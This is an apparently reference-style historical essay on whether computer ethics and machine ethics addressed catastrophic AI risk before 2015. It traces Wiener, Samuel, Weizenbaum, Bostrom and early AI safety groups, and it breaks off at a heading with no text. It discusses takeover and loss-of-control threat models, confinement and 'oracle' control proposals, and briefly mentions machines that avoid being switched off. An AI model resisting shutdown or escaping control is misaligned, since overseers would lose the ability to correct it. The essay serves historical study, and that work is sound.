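# Did Computer Ethics and Machine Ethics Address Catastrophic AI Risk Before 2015?

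## The question, the two fields and what counts as addressing a risk

Computer ethics, an academic field named in the 1970s, studies the moral problems that arise when people build and use computers. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that took shape around 2005, try to build ethical decision making into the machines themselves. Together the two fields would seem to cover most of the moral problems computers could cause, including the worst, which is that AI systems might one day harm a whole society or escape human control.

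People who worried about that outcome before 2015 often complained that no academic field was working on it. According to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, later described a January 2015 conference as the beginning of serious academic attention to AI risk. Either two fields with their own conferences and textbooks had spent years on the ethics of computers and missed the most serious question in their subject, or Soares was wrong and the newcomers had not read the literature. The answer depends largely on what one means by an AI catastrophe and how much a field has to do to count as paying attention to it.

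### Computer ethics

In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that his cases often became more complicated, or changed in character, when a computer was involved. He proposed a new branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology" and called it computer ethics. The field took shape in 1985, when Deborah Johnson published the first major textbook and James Moor published the article "What Is Computer Ethics?". Johnson's book set the research agenda for more than a decade: software ownership, the effects of computers on privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and how technology distributes power. A national conference in 1991 drew four hundred people, a European series called ETHICOMP began in 1995, and Jeroen van den Hoven founded the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*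 in 1999. This history comes from *Computer and Information Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the philosopher Terrell Bynum, who took part in the events he describes and helped organise both the 1991 conference and ETHICOMP.

Accounts differ on when computer ethics began. Bynum starts in the 1940s with Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, although Wiener did not see himself as creating a branch of ethics and Maner did not know Wiener's ethical work when he named the field. An earlier entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* (2006), places Donn Parker next after Wiener. Parker published rules of ethics for information processing in 1968 and led the drafting of the first code of conduct for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer professionals. The choice of founder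 affects the answer because the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names Wiener among the early voices concerned about losing control of machines. A history that starts with Maner leaves out Wiener's early concern, so any evidence that the field shared it has to come from later work.

### Machine ethics

Computer ethicists mostly ask what people should do with computers, while machine ethicists ask what the computer should do and how an engineer could get it to do that. In a hospital, for instance, a computer ethicist might ask who may read the patients' records, and a machine ethicist might ask whether a robot that hands out medicine should urge a patient who refuses a dose to take it, or call a doctor.

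The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. In *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in a magazine for AI researchers, the science writer Waldrop (1987) argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, and that people might therefore need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". Waldrop saw a hint of how this could work in programs by the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, in which a hierarchy of goals steered the reasoning. The hard part would be working out what the ethical goals should be. Later writers on AI catastrophe start from a similar problem, a machine with goals nobody properly chose. But Waldrop's article treated machines that destroy their creators as a worn-out plot. It opened with Isaac Asimov, who had grown tired of such stories and began writing about robots with engineered safeguards.

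Machine ethics formed as a field in the autumn of 2005, when the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium on the subject led by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. The Andersons edited a volume called *Machine Ethics* in 2011. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two other leading figures, wrote about "artificial moral agents", machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The border between machine ethics and computer ethics was never very firm. Moor contributed to both, and much of the work in machine ethics appeared in journals the two fields shared, such as *Ethics and Information Technology*.

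### Three kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems harm a whole society or humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. At least three distinct risks fit this definition.

One kind of risk is a large accident, in which someone gives an automated system authority over something dangerous, the system makes an error, and the damage spreads before anyone can step in. The standard example is a machine that starts a war by misreading a situation, and Wiener had argued against letting war-game machines make decisions. The machine need not be very intelligent, and any survivors may regain control of it afterwards.

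Another is dependence, in which people hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back. This can happen without any machine resisting them. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it "passive" loss of control, where people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds two reasons why people would do this: competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions.

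Most people now think of takeover, in which a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual task, acts in ways that defeat people's attempts to correct or stop it. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* reproduces the passage in which he says that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

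Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop what machines do, covers both dependence and takeover. Current official definitions differ on how bad the state must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One runaway system would meet that definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the stricter definition from the 2026 edition of the international report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. On that reading, dependence counts only if ending it would be impossible or extremely costly for a society. Both definitions are much newer than the texts in dispute, so it is fair to search a book from the 1970s for a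 description of the state, but not for the phrase itself.

Whether a text counts as addressing catastrophic AI risk can depend on which risk the reader has in mind. In 1978 Maner put together a "starter kit" for people who wanted to teach computer ethics, which was among the field's earliest teaching materials. Its topics, in Bynum's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, included privacy, computer crime, computer decisions, professional codes and "technological dependence". The last of these could cover gradual loss of control, but nothing on the list covers takeover. Even that heading is weak evidence, because "technological dependence" could just as well mean a bank that cannot open when its computer is down as a civilisation whose people no longer know how to run it.

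The same ambiguity affects the histories. Vincent Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, writes that ethicists of the early data-processing era dealt with privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. He lists existential risk from AI among the issues that did not exist then. That may well be right about what ethicists discussed, at least for takeover, but the idea was available, since Good's paper was in print by 1965. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that the largest share of researchers' attention has gone to takeover scenarios, in which AI systems actively undermine control without anyone having intended it. A researcher thinking of takeover could read a warning about dependence and not recognise that it concerns the same subject.

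### Four grades of addressing a question

"Addressing" a question is just as broad a term. It can cover anything from a single sentence in a preface to a twenty-year research programme. This reference distinguishes these with its own four-grade scale, which is not established in the literature.

- *Mention*: a writer names the risk. The test is whether one can point to the sentence.
- *Argue*: a writer gives reasons for thinking the risk real or unreal, urgent or remote. The test is whether an opponent would find a premise to dispute. Reasons for dismissing the risk count as fully as reasons for alarm.
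- *Research*: people work on the problem over a period of years and build on what others have done. The test is whether later papers extend or correct earlier ones.
- *Take responsibility*: a field says that the question is its own and answers for it. The test is whether its codes, curricula or statements of scope include the question, so that outsiders could reproach the field if nobody did the work.

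Waldrop's opening about robots and their creators is a mention. Maner's heading is at most a mention, and only of dependence. An example of taking responsibility comes from a different question, the professional conduct of programmers. Parker's committee wrote a code of conduct, and once the ACM adopted it in 1973, others could hold the profession to it. The grades need not come in order, since a profession can write a duty into its code before anybody knows how to fulfil it. A single text can mention a risk or argue about it, but research and responsibility are grades for groups, so one philosopher's excellent chapter does not count as a field's research.

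That raises the question of who belongs to the group. Citations and replies by machine ethicists are better evidence that a paper belongs to their field than its heading in an index. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on how to control a superintelligent "oracle" under machine ethics. If that heading were enough, machine ethics was doing research on takeover three years before the cut-off. But all three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and an index's editors can list a paper under machine ethics even if no machine ethicist has taken up its problem.

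### Why the line falls at 2015

In 2014 Bostrom, the Oxford institute's director, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent machine could be extremely hard to control and that its goals might determine humanity's future. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit started the year before, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and others to San Juan. The programme, in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gave three hours to the topic "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke there. One of the questions for the session was whether "friendly AI" is possible. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the project of building a superintelligence whose goals are and stay good for people, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. A session on law and ethics the next morning was largely about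 liability and regulation, but it also covered how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want. Moor and Wallach both attended the conference, but neither is among the named speakers or panellists.

An open letter followed within days. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The printed version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists Moor and Wallach among the earliest signatories. It calls for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and refers to "potential pitfalls" but not to extinction or superintelligence, so it barely counts as a mention on the scale above. Musk gave $10 million for a research programme the same month, according to the Future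 of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

The letter's substance is in a longer paper that accompanied it under the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The paper lists machine ethics as a short-term priority, under law and ethics, and gives the example of a self-driving car that must weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. It puts superintelligence, and machines that would avoid being switched off, under the long-term priorities, which it organises by the technical headings of verification, validity, security and control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also call it "the duty of AI researchers" to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial. This is a claim of responsibility in the sense of the fourth grade, made by AI researchers and a physicist.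 Moor and Wallach had signed the letter, whose attached agenda placed loss of control outside machine ethics.

The 2015 cutoff is not perfectly clean, because AI researchers had already discussed the subject in an AAAI panel of 2008–09. Russell and colleagues quote the panel's subgroup on long-term concerns, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still recommended more research. In 2015, money and attention from outside the two ethics fields increased. It is therefore hard to tell whether computer ethicists who wrote about superintelligence after that January came to the question through their own field or were responding to the newcomers.

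There are three competing views of the years before 2015. The first is that catastrophic AI risk was an orphaned question, one that no expert community saw as its job to answer, and that outsiders took it up because nobody else would. The second is that computer ethics raised loss of control near its beginning, above all in the work of the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, so the newcomers were repeating an old warning. The third is that machine ethicists considered superintelligence and set it aside for reasons, as Wallach and Allen did in their book *Moral Machines*, in which case outsiders perhaps should have deferred to those reasons more than they did.

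## The view that nobody owned the question

The people who complained most that catastrophic AI risk was nobody's job worked at or near two small institutes, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Singularity Institute, which worked on Friendly AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

Their complaint conflates a weak claim, that very few people worked on the risk, with a strong one, that no academic field accepted the risk as its responsibility. Only the strong claim would make the risk an orphaned question. Neither claim implies the other. A field can accept a question and have only two people working on it, and a hundred people across ten departments can work on a question that no department treats as its responsibility.

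### Why no field would take it

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the Singularity Institute's case in a few pages and listed research programmes they wanted to start. Theoretical computer scientists would study programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals. Neuroscientists and social scientists would study computer emulations of human brains, and others would model the growth of AI with tools from economics, game theory and computer security. The institute hoped to "seed" this work because it was "too small to carry out all the needed research".

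None of the jobs on the list is for an ethicist. The paper borrows an idea about moral progress from the philosopher John Rawls, but its bibliography has nothing by Moor, the Andersons, or Wallach and Allen. In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015), Bostrom wanted similar recruits, namely mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists working closely with AI practitioners, and "maybe some philosophy". So the field these writers thought was missing was only partly an ethics field.

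*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a Cambridge handbook, argued that the ethics of machines that act across thousands of unforeseen situations would probably "differ fundamentally" from the ethics of technologies that do not think. The designer of a toaster imagines what will happen inside it and makes those events safe. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, could not predict its moves, because to do so they would have had to play chess as well as it did. They could be confident only that its moves would tend towards winning positions. Makers of the machines Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind would face the same problem with safety. They would have to check what the machine was trying to do, since they could not check everything it might do, and they would have to treat moral reasoning itself as something to engineer.

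Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also explained why universities would neglect the largest risks. These risks span several disciplines, and no ready-made method fits them. He expected too much of any new funding to go to minor risks that an established discipline could study in its usual way, at the expense of areas such as machine superintelligence. Safety from extinction is also a public good whose benefits go mostly to people who do not exist yet and cannot pay for it.

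This explanation strengthens the view that nobody owned the question because it doesn't require anyone to have been negligent. The question could have fallen outside every department's remit even if every ethicist was conscientious. But the explanation shows only why neglect would be unsurprising, not whether computer ethicists and machine ethicists did neglect the question.

### Two communities

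Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, harshly criticized the ethicists' work in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which the institute circulated around 2012. They listed the names under which people discussed the ethics of machines: machine ethics, computer ethics, robot ethics, roboethics, robot rights, machine morals, artificial morals, computational ethics, cyborg ethics, "ethicALife" and Friendly AI. The rapid growth of this research, they wrote, "has not brought real progress". They thought most of the papers did little more than argue about which human school of ethics to install in a machine, with Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish ethics among the candidates. They also objected that machine ethicists considered only machines of roughly human intelligence or below,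 which left out the most important case, since a machine at the human level would probably not stay there for long.

The remark about progress is a judgement of quality and has little to do with ownership, because a field can own a question and handle it badly. The remark about scope matters more, but Yampolskiy and Fox cite only one source for it, another paper by Yampolskiy. Their own list also counts against it, because if Friendly AI is one variety of machine ethics, then some machine ethicists were discussing superintelligence. For computer ethics, the list gives only one reference, a 1996 article.

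Their remedy broke less with machine ethics than their tone suggests. They proposed that philosophers extend the existing discussion to superhuman machines, and that a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", supplement the philosophy with applied science. They also wanted safety engineers to follow the latest work in machine ethics where it applied to generally capable AI.

A later survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), drew the boundary more carefully. It reviewed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The survey went online in a physics journal in December 2014, a few weeks before the San Juan conference. In a footnote, Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala, who worked at MIRI, observe that "two separate communities" had been researching automated moral decisions.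 One, which had no established name and which they call "AGI ethics", concentrated on advanced general AI. The other, already known as machine ethics, typically dealt with more immediate applications of the AI of the day.

This footnote is the best evidence that holders of the orphan view offer for the strong claim. It is more specific than a complaint about neglect because it describes what the established field was doing instead. It also fits the survey's account of how machine ethics began. As machines become more autonomous, people have fewer chances to step in before something goes wrong and must rely on the machine to choose well. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed, as an example, and say that such worries led to the creation of machine ethics. If so, the field began with concern about a mild loss of control,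 which made it the natural candidate to address more severe cases.

The same footnote makes it hard to say that nobody was doing the work. A community was working on advanced AI, and its work counts as research on this reference's scale. Yampolskiy and Fox trace one line of it. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining very capable machines so that people could study their outputs safely. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping new AIs inside simulated worlds until people understood how they behaved. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom developed the idea into an "oracle" that only answers questions, and Yampolskiy then treated confinement as a formal problem in computer security. The orphan view therefore needs qualifying, because researchers were working on the question even though they had no recognised discipline behind them.

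Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the machine ethics literature only where it seemed relevant and left out papers that seemed too focused on narrow systems, so nobody can work out from their bibliography what share of machine ethics touched on catastrophe. They did use some of it, and thought that "incremental machine ethics", which solves moral problems one at a time without a complete theory of value, might be workable if AI became powerful slowly.

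### Papers, people and money

Several numbers circulated in support of the view that nobody owned the question. The best known come from a chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which compares how many academic papers the database Scopus listed in August 2012 on dung beetles, *Star Trek*, zinc oxalate and human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in a book critical of research on existential risk, puts the figures at 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

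The contrast held up when the forum post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* repeated the comparison on Google Scholar in February 2019, counting results since 2018. It found 1,830 for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the second figure to 940, and adding natural threats such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180. Excluding citation-only results put extinction ahead, but the post's author read a sample and found that many of the "risk" papers were about something else.

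However, none of Bostrom's four search terms mentions AI. The chart measures how often scholars used a phrase, so an article about people becoming unable to switch off the computers that run their economy would not be counted unless it contained the words "human extinction". Bostrom concedes in a note that much academic literature bears on individual existential risks, even though treatments of the subject as a whole are rare. His chart is reasonable evidence that extinction was not an academic topic in 2012, but it provides very little evidence about AI.

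Sotala and Yampolskiy's bibliography gives a better idea of the literature on AI risk itself. It has more than 300 entries, which is evidence against the view that nobody was working on the subject, although some entries concern things like the speed of supercomputers. At least 33 are by Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson or the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose paper on the subject the 2005 machine ethics symposium had rejected. Seven of Yudkowsky's eight entries point to his own website, his institute's or the forum Less Wrong. A literature on AI risk did exist, then, but a scholar who read only the ethics journals could easily have missed much of it.

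In 2014, Bostrom also told Kathleen Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that there were "maybe six people working full time on this AI control problem", meaning the technical problem of keeping a superintelligence under control. This offhand estimate leaves out anyone who worked on the problem part-time, such as professors with other duties, and anyone who studied gradual dependence instead of superintelligence.

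Budgets were small too, as one would expect with so few people. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014 and spent $1.75 million on it between them. They split the work about evenly, and the Oxford institute's half went mostly to broad strategy, with limited technical research. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates $111.2 million for 2024, more than sixty times the 2014 figure, though the two estimates do not count quite the same things.

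The 2014 figure is good evidence for the weak claim, but using it to support the strong claim is close to circular. AI Impacts counted projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field identified as such, and excluded mainstream computer science on verification and control. A machine ethicist who spent 2014 writing about superintelligence on a university salary would probably have added nothing to the total. Ethicists were also missing from the newcomers' organisations. AI Impacts lists ethics research among the functions that the AI safety community lacked before its recent growth.

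The most public version of the complaint came in the spring of 2014, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote the article *Stephen Hawking* for The Independent. They wrote that people were treating AI more or less as if a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades and they had simply replied that they would leave the lights on. They added that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside non-profit institutes" and gave four examples of such institutes: CSER in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The article does not count the research or say what makes it serious. Russell's name probably did the most for the article's credibility, because he had co-written a leading AI textbook and knew what his colleagues worked on, but he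 had no special knowledge of what computer ethicists were doing.

That so few people worked on the risk is a problem only if it deserved more attention. Some philosophers thought it deserved less. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Alfred Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that should not go to unlikely futures, and that Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention from nearer threats. They reply that if an asteroid impact that threatens civilisation happens once in a hundred thousand years, the chance of one in the next century is below 0.1%, yet most people still think the subject worth studying. The chance of AGI within the century seemed to them considerably higher. This is a sound argument for having some researchers study the risk, and six was not many, but it doesn't show which field they should have come from.

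### Founders with a motive

Nearly everyone quoted so far had something to gain from the view that nobody owned the question. People founding a field have an obvious reason to say that nobody else is working on it. Yampolskiy and Fox declared machine ethics a disappointment in a paper that proposed a new field. Bostrom told The Register that the control problem had been "almost completely ignored until recently" and that money spent on it would do a lot of good, and his own institute was one of the few places that could spend it. The newspaper article was also less independent than it looked. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted when announcing it that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark had also helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute told its readers that the article cited the institute's own work.

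The newcomers' motive is a reason to check their claim, and the weak version of it holds up. Even the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members had no rival field to promote, wanted more research. The newcomers also volunteered evidence that weakened their own case. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the worry was not new and that early thinkers such as Good had voiced it. Yampolskiy and Fox admit that some work on safety had begun. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom called research on the control problem a "tiny but burgeoning field", which implies that some people were already working on it. The Singularity Institute was also asking other people to do most of the work, although it hoped they would do it on the institute's terms.

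The strong claim is harder to defend in this way. Its best feature is that it would be easy to refute. A critic would need only one professional code, syllabus or statement of scope in which computer ethicists or machine ethicists took on the risk of losing control of machines, whatever the motives of Bostrom or Yampolskiy. But the newcomers did not search for such a document. They did engage with machine ethics, and Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute argued directly against the moral theories that its researchers hoped to program. But the newcomers barely discussed computer ethics, the older and larger field. Their claim that no field had accepted the question therefore rested on an impression of machine ethics and little more than an assumption about computer ethics.

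## The view that computer ethics began with loss of control

Histories of computer ethics count Wiener and Weizenbaum among the field's founders, and both warned that people might lose control of their machines. Wiener did so in 1960 and Weizenbaum in a 1976 book, published the same year Maner named the field. If these warnings count as computer ethics, the newcomers were wrong to assume that the field had never raised the question.

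### Wiener on speed and literal goals

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against what he saw as most people's assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. They inferred that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of humanity.

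Wiener's main evidence against this belief was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines gave fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weights best matched the wins, and adopted them. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped "the completely effective control" of its maker. The loss of control was limited, since the programmer could still switch the machine off and losing at checkers harms nobody. But the programmer no longer knew in detail why the machine made its moves.

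Wiener then turned to speed. He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But if the machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, the understanding comes too late to be of use, much as a driver may hit a wall before he has time to react. A working off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator may not know until too late that the machine needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

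His other argument was about goals. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener found the same pattern in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

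He took the case of nuclear war most seriously. He thought it quite likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

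The two arguments depend on each other, because people can correct a badly stated goal if they notice it in time, and a very fast machine needs no correction if its goal is right. Wiener therefore combined them, writing that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. Half a century later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky made a very similar point about checking what a machine is trying to do. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, points out the "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

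Wiener also drew an analogy with slavery. Slaveholders want a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters, and he thought that the domination Butler had foreseen was coming nearer as machines worked at a higher and higher psychological level. This is the closest he came to describing a takeover, and he gave little more than the analogy to support it. He also expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thought "for a long time at least". As a remedy, he proposed that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance, but he did not say how.

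### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener relied on, published a reply four months later in the same journal, *Science*, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied. He defended the belief that a machine puts out only what people have put into it, and said that scientists, not just the public, had held this belief since Charles Babbage designed his calculating engines. He thought that a machine could never develop a will of its own, however elaborately it carried out people's wishes.

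This answers the slavery analogy well. A slave disobeys because he has wishes of his own, and it is fair to ask where a machine would get wishes.

Samuel's reply does not answer the other two arguments, since neither requires the machine to have a will. The owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt because the factory does exactly what he told it to do. Samuel treated a machine as safe if all its aims came from its programmer, but Wiener's complaint was that people state their aims too badly for that to be reassuring. The checkers program does not fit Samuel's principle very well either. He had put in the procedure that determined its weights, but he could not have said in advance what the weights would be.

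Samuel allowed for one possible exception, the networks of many simple elements that engineers hoped to build and train. Because nobody would know their internal connections, such networks would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. But the largest that anyone could then build was closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he did not think it a threat. His exception now applies to the leading AI systems, which are descendants of those networks.

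Samuel did not change his mind about the general danger. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on Wiener's earlier and calmer paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article. Another version of these comments refers to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

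Wiener's article clearly reaches the second of the four grades, *argue*, because within months Samuel had found a premise in it to dispute. It covers a large accident very well but covers takeover in little depth.

### Whether Wiener belonged to computer ethics

It is less clear whether this was an argument *in computer ethics*. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum dates computer ethics from the Second World War. Wiener was helping to design an anti-aircraft cannon when he realised that combining cybernetics with the new electronic computers would have enormous social and ethical consequences. Soon after the war he began to write and lecture about them, which he thought he had a duty to do. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his autobiography, where he describes deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about both the dangers and the possibilities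 of the new developments.

Someone can found a field without knowing it. Historians call Gregor Mendel the founder of genetics, although he died before the field had a name. But biologists rediscovered Mendel's paper in 1900 and built genetics on it, whereas Maner set up computer ethics without knowing Wiener's ethical work, and Bynum connected the two afterwards. Replies from computer ethicists would be better evidence that Wiener's article belongs to the field, but the best-known reply came from an engineer at IBM.

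Wiener is therefore better described as a forerunner of computer ethics than as a member of the field. A well-known scientist, he set out the problem of control in a leading journal sixteen years before computer ethics had a name, and forty years before the computer scientist Bill Joy's much-discussed essay on the dangers of new technology. His article does not show that computer ethicists took up the problem, but it does mean they cannot be excused on the grounds that nobody could have thought of it in time.

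### What ELIZA taught Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum has a better claim to belong to computer ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2006 entry credits his book, his courses at MIT and his many speeches with inspiring people who went on to work in the field. He was a computer scientist who became interested in the subject through a program he had written.

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which kept up a typed conversation by applying simple rules to the user's words. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who called it a "short, tricky program, based on sleight of hand" and wrote that it led Weizenbaum to ask himself serious questions about mystification and the computer.

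Joseph Weizenbaum at first expected people's mystification with computer programs to wear off. In his 1966 paper *ELIZA—A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication Between Man and Machine*, he wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but that once a program's inner workings are explained, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks he could have written it himself.

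ELIZA's users reacted differently. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and of course knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. He wrote that he had not realised that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Some psychiatrists hoped that programs like ELIZA could treat patients.

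The secretary's request is weaker evidence than Weizenbaum took it to be, since a person can want privacy while writing a diary without having delusions about the diary. The psychiatrists' interest is better evidence, because they were prepared to give such programs responsibility for patients. Weizenbaum's worry about control starts with people's readiness to rely on a program that its author could have explained to them in an afternoon. They would have even less protection against relying on programs that nobody could explain.

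### Programs that nobody understands

Those programs are the subject of "Incomprehensible Programs", the ninth chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In it, Weizenbaum quotes Wiener on machines whose behaviour people understand too late, and comments that what Wiener described as a possibility had long since become reality. Weizenbaum thus built on Wiener's article, which Maner had not done.

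Wiener thought operators could lose control of machines because machines are fast and can learn, but Weizenbaum attributed the loss of control to the size of the systems. Many programmers add to or patch a large system over many years and then leave, and nobody who remains has a theory of how the whole thing works.

He describes how an organisation brings in a computer system to help its staff analyse problems and make decisions. The system grows until its users can no longer understand it, and by then they cannot manage without it. Nobody can find out the rules on which its decisions rest, and nobody dares to change them much, because a substantial change to a system that no one understands may stop it working, possibly for good. The system can therefore only grow, and the more people rely on it, the more legitimate its results seem. *The Limits of Computation*, which rereads the book in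 the light of ChatGPT, also emphasises that systems can both surpass their users' understanding and become indispensable to them.

Weizenbaum had already argued in his first chapter that such a step may be impossible to reverse. People make what he called an "irreversible commitment" when they build a computer so deeply into an institution that removing it would fatally damage the institution, and they may do so without noticing. He thought American government and business had done this after the war. In his view, they could have managed without computers at the start but had since reshaped themselves around them.

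His most striking examples are military. In Vietnam, he wrote, officers who didn't know how their computers worked used them to choose which hamlets to bomb and which areas to declare free-fire zones. During the secret bombing of Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers turned true strike reports from the field into false ones, and senior officials who were allowed to see the secret output believed it. Weizenbaum quotes Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's highest-ranking officer, who complained that they had become "slaves to these damned computers". He concluded that policymakers had handed responsibility for decisions to a technology they didn't understand while imagining that they were making policy, and that nobody was responsible as a result.

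The Cambodian example illustrates misplaced trust in a computer's output and has little to do with incomprehensible systems, since whoever arranged for the program to give false output understood it. The Vietnam example is closer to what he had in mind, but even there a general could have ordered his officers to stop using the computers, and the war would have gone on without them. Neither example comes close to the irreversible commitment described in the first chapter. A more ordinary case, such as a tax office or an airline, would illustrate that better.

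Bruce Buchanan, an AI researcher at Stanford, made the most relevant objection in a 1976 review that Fujita (2023) reproduces. He admitted that many managers had "abdicated some responsibility to technology", but replied that a competent manager will understand the scope and limitations of a tool before using it. As stated, this does not answer Weizenbaum, who was writing about systems whose limitations no manager could discover by studying them. A stronger version of the objection is that an institution might learn the limits of a program through trials, as doctors do with a drug, often without knowing how it works. Trials would probably be enough for a program that does the same routine job every day, but they would not help much with one that plans for a nuclear attack, because nobody can test it under realistic conditions.

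### Tasks for people only

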